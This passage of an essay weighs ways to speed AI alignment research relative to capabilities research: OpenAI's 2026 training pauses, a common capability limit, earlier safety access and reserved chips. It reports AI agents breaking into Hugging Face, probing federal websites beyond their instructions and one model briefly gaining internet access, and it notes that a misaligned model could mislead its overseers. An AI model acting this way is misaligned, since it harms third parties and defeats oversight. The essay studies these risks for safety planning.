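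Finnveden lists several ways the plan could fail. If the alignment methods need human supervisors, there may be too few of them, and they think at human speed. A thief who copied the model would wipe out the lead at once. The group might also need to sell access to its model to pay for training, and its products would give rivals clues about how the model works. Worst of all, the group could misjudge which models are safe enough to use, and a safe model is not much help until its developers have good reason to believe it is safe.

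### What OpenAI's pauses achieved

OpenAI has tried smaller versions of this. It restricted work on its research computers after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

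The order in which OpenAI restarted projects matters more here than the length of the pause. It had to move each project into a more secure computing environment, and it moved safety and alignment projects first. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reported a shift of resources towards safety. Alignment research had an advantage for as long as other projects had to wait.

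The pause of September 2026 was broader. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI promised to resume only once it had more safeguards, and expected to pause again in future. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them briefly gained limited internet access. It resumed on October 1, less than two weeks after stopping.

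The pause gave alignment research very little time to catch up. If capabilities research stopped for two weeks while alignment research continued at twice its old pace, alignment would gain four weeks of progress, about a quarter of one percent of its 30 research-years. It probably gained less, because researchers need to evaluate the most capable models to find out whether they are aligned, and OpenAI had stopped those evaluations too. But OpenAI paused to secure its computers, so it would be unfair to call the pause a failure for not advancing alignment research.

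OpenAI's pauses also did not stop its rivals. During the August slowdown, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself released a new model four days after announcing the pause. If a rival is two weeks behind, a two-week pause uses up the whole lead and barely delays the danger.

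A rule that OpenAI proposed during the September pause could have a larger effect. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Under a strict version of this rule, capabilities research could go no faster than the company could show that its runs were safe, so the ratio of the two speedups would matter much less. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make these arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. A company that judges its own documents could also lower the standard when a deadline approached.

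### A limit that every company accepts

A common limit would remove the penalty for stopping alone. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that the leading developers agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, with further limits to follow. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In the running example, everybody would stop at 10 research-years, and alignment researchers could take as long as they needed to reach the milestone.

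Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to the limit than they are. Developers could largely fix this by measuring perplexity per character of the same text instead of per token.

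Getting developers to agree to a limit is harder. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to pace AI at all, let alone to persuade every leading developer to do it together. A company that believes it is about to overtake the others has the most to lose from a limit. Negotiating one also takes calendar time, and a large speedup leaves little of it.

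### Earlier access and reserved chips

A company can favour alignment without stopping any research, for example by letting safety researchers use each new model before capabilities researchers do. If the speedup from the newest model doubles every year, six months' earlier access would always give alignment research √2 ≈ 1.4 times the speedup of capabilities research. Alignment research would then be 47 percent done when the danger arrived. With three months' earlier access, it would be about 40 percent done.

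OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments and companies to give cyber defenders advanced AI during a "defender's window", before attackers can widely use the same abilities. Giving safety researchers a similar head start on alignment would mean making the company's own capabilities researchers wait, and every month they wait may help a competitor. Safety researchers would also be the first to rely on a model that hardly anyone had tested. If it was misaligned, it could mislead them as they tried to detect the misalignment.

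Reserving computing power for alignment may require giving up less capabilities progress. Suppose a company raises alignment's share of its research chips from 5 to 10 percent. Capabilities research loses about a twentieth of its chips and slows by at most 5 percent. If alignment researchers used the chips only for experiments, with the weight of 0.2 that the earlier example implies, doubling them would make the field 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 times as fast. But when AI agents do most of the research, chips also supply the labour. Doubling them could then almost double the pace, taking alignment from 33 percent to about 67 percent.

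The real gain would be smaller, because copies of a model repeat one another's work and people have to check at least some of the results. A company could also meet its target by relabelling ordinary product work as safety research, so any such promise needs a definition that outsiders can check. OpenAI's new monitoring system, for instance, uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. That is a substantial amount of computing power for safety, but it is used to catch misbehaviour rather than to learn how to prevent it.

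### Teaching AI the skills that alignment needs

AI is worst at the conceptual work that alignment research needs most, so improving its conceptual skill could speed up alignment relative to capabilities. Greenblatt and Julian Stastny have argued for accelerating the abilities that safety research requires while advancing general capabilities as little as possible. They think it is safer to hand research over to AI systems that are not yet much more capable than people. Researchers could record philosophers at work and use the recordings as training data, or write tests of conceptual reasoning that AI companies could use to improve their models.

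Critics reply that capabilities research needs the same skills. An AI system that can reason well about problems that have no clear score might also invent a better way to train models. Asking a model to "think step by step" helped lead to reasoning models, which are much more capable in general, though it had looked like a harmless way to get better answers. They add that developers lack trustworthy AI researchers even more than skilled ones, and that better philosophical reasoning would not by itself make a model honest.

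Defenders answer that training a model on one kind of task often improves it only a little at others. Teaching it a rare language, for example, might not make it noticeably better at designing chips. AI companies also spend so heavily on general research ability that a small outside project would add little to it, whereas few people are working on philosophy.

Some spillover into capabilities research is acceptable as long as alignment gains more. If better conceptual reasoning made alignment research 20 percent faster and capabilities research 5 percent faster, the share of alignment work finished before the danger arrives would rise from 33 to 38 percent. The danger would arrive after about 9.5 years instead of 10, so institutions would have half a year less. If both fields became 20 percent faster, the share would not change, and institutions would lose more than a year and a half. Researchers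 can find out which case is closer to the truth by training a small model on conceptual problems and testing it on both kinds of research before anyone applies the method to a large model.
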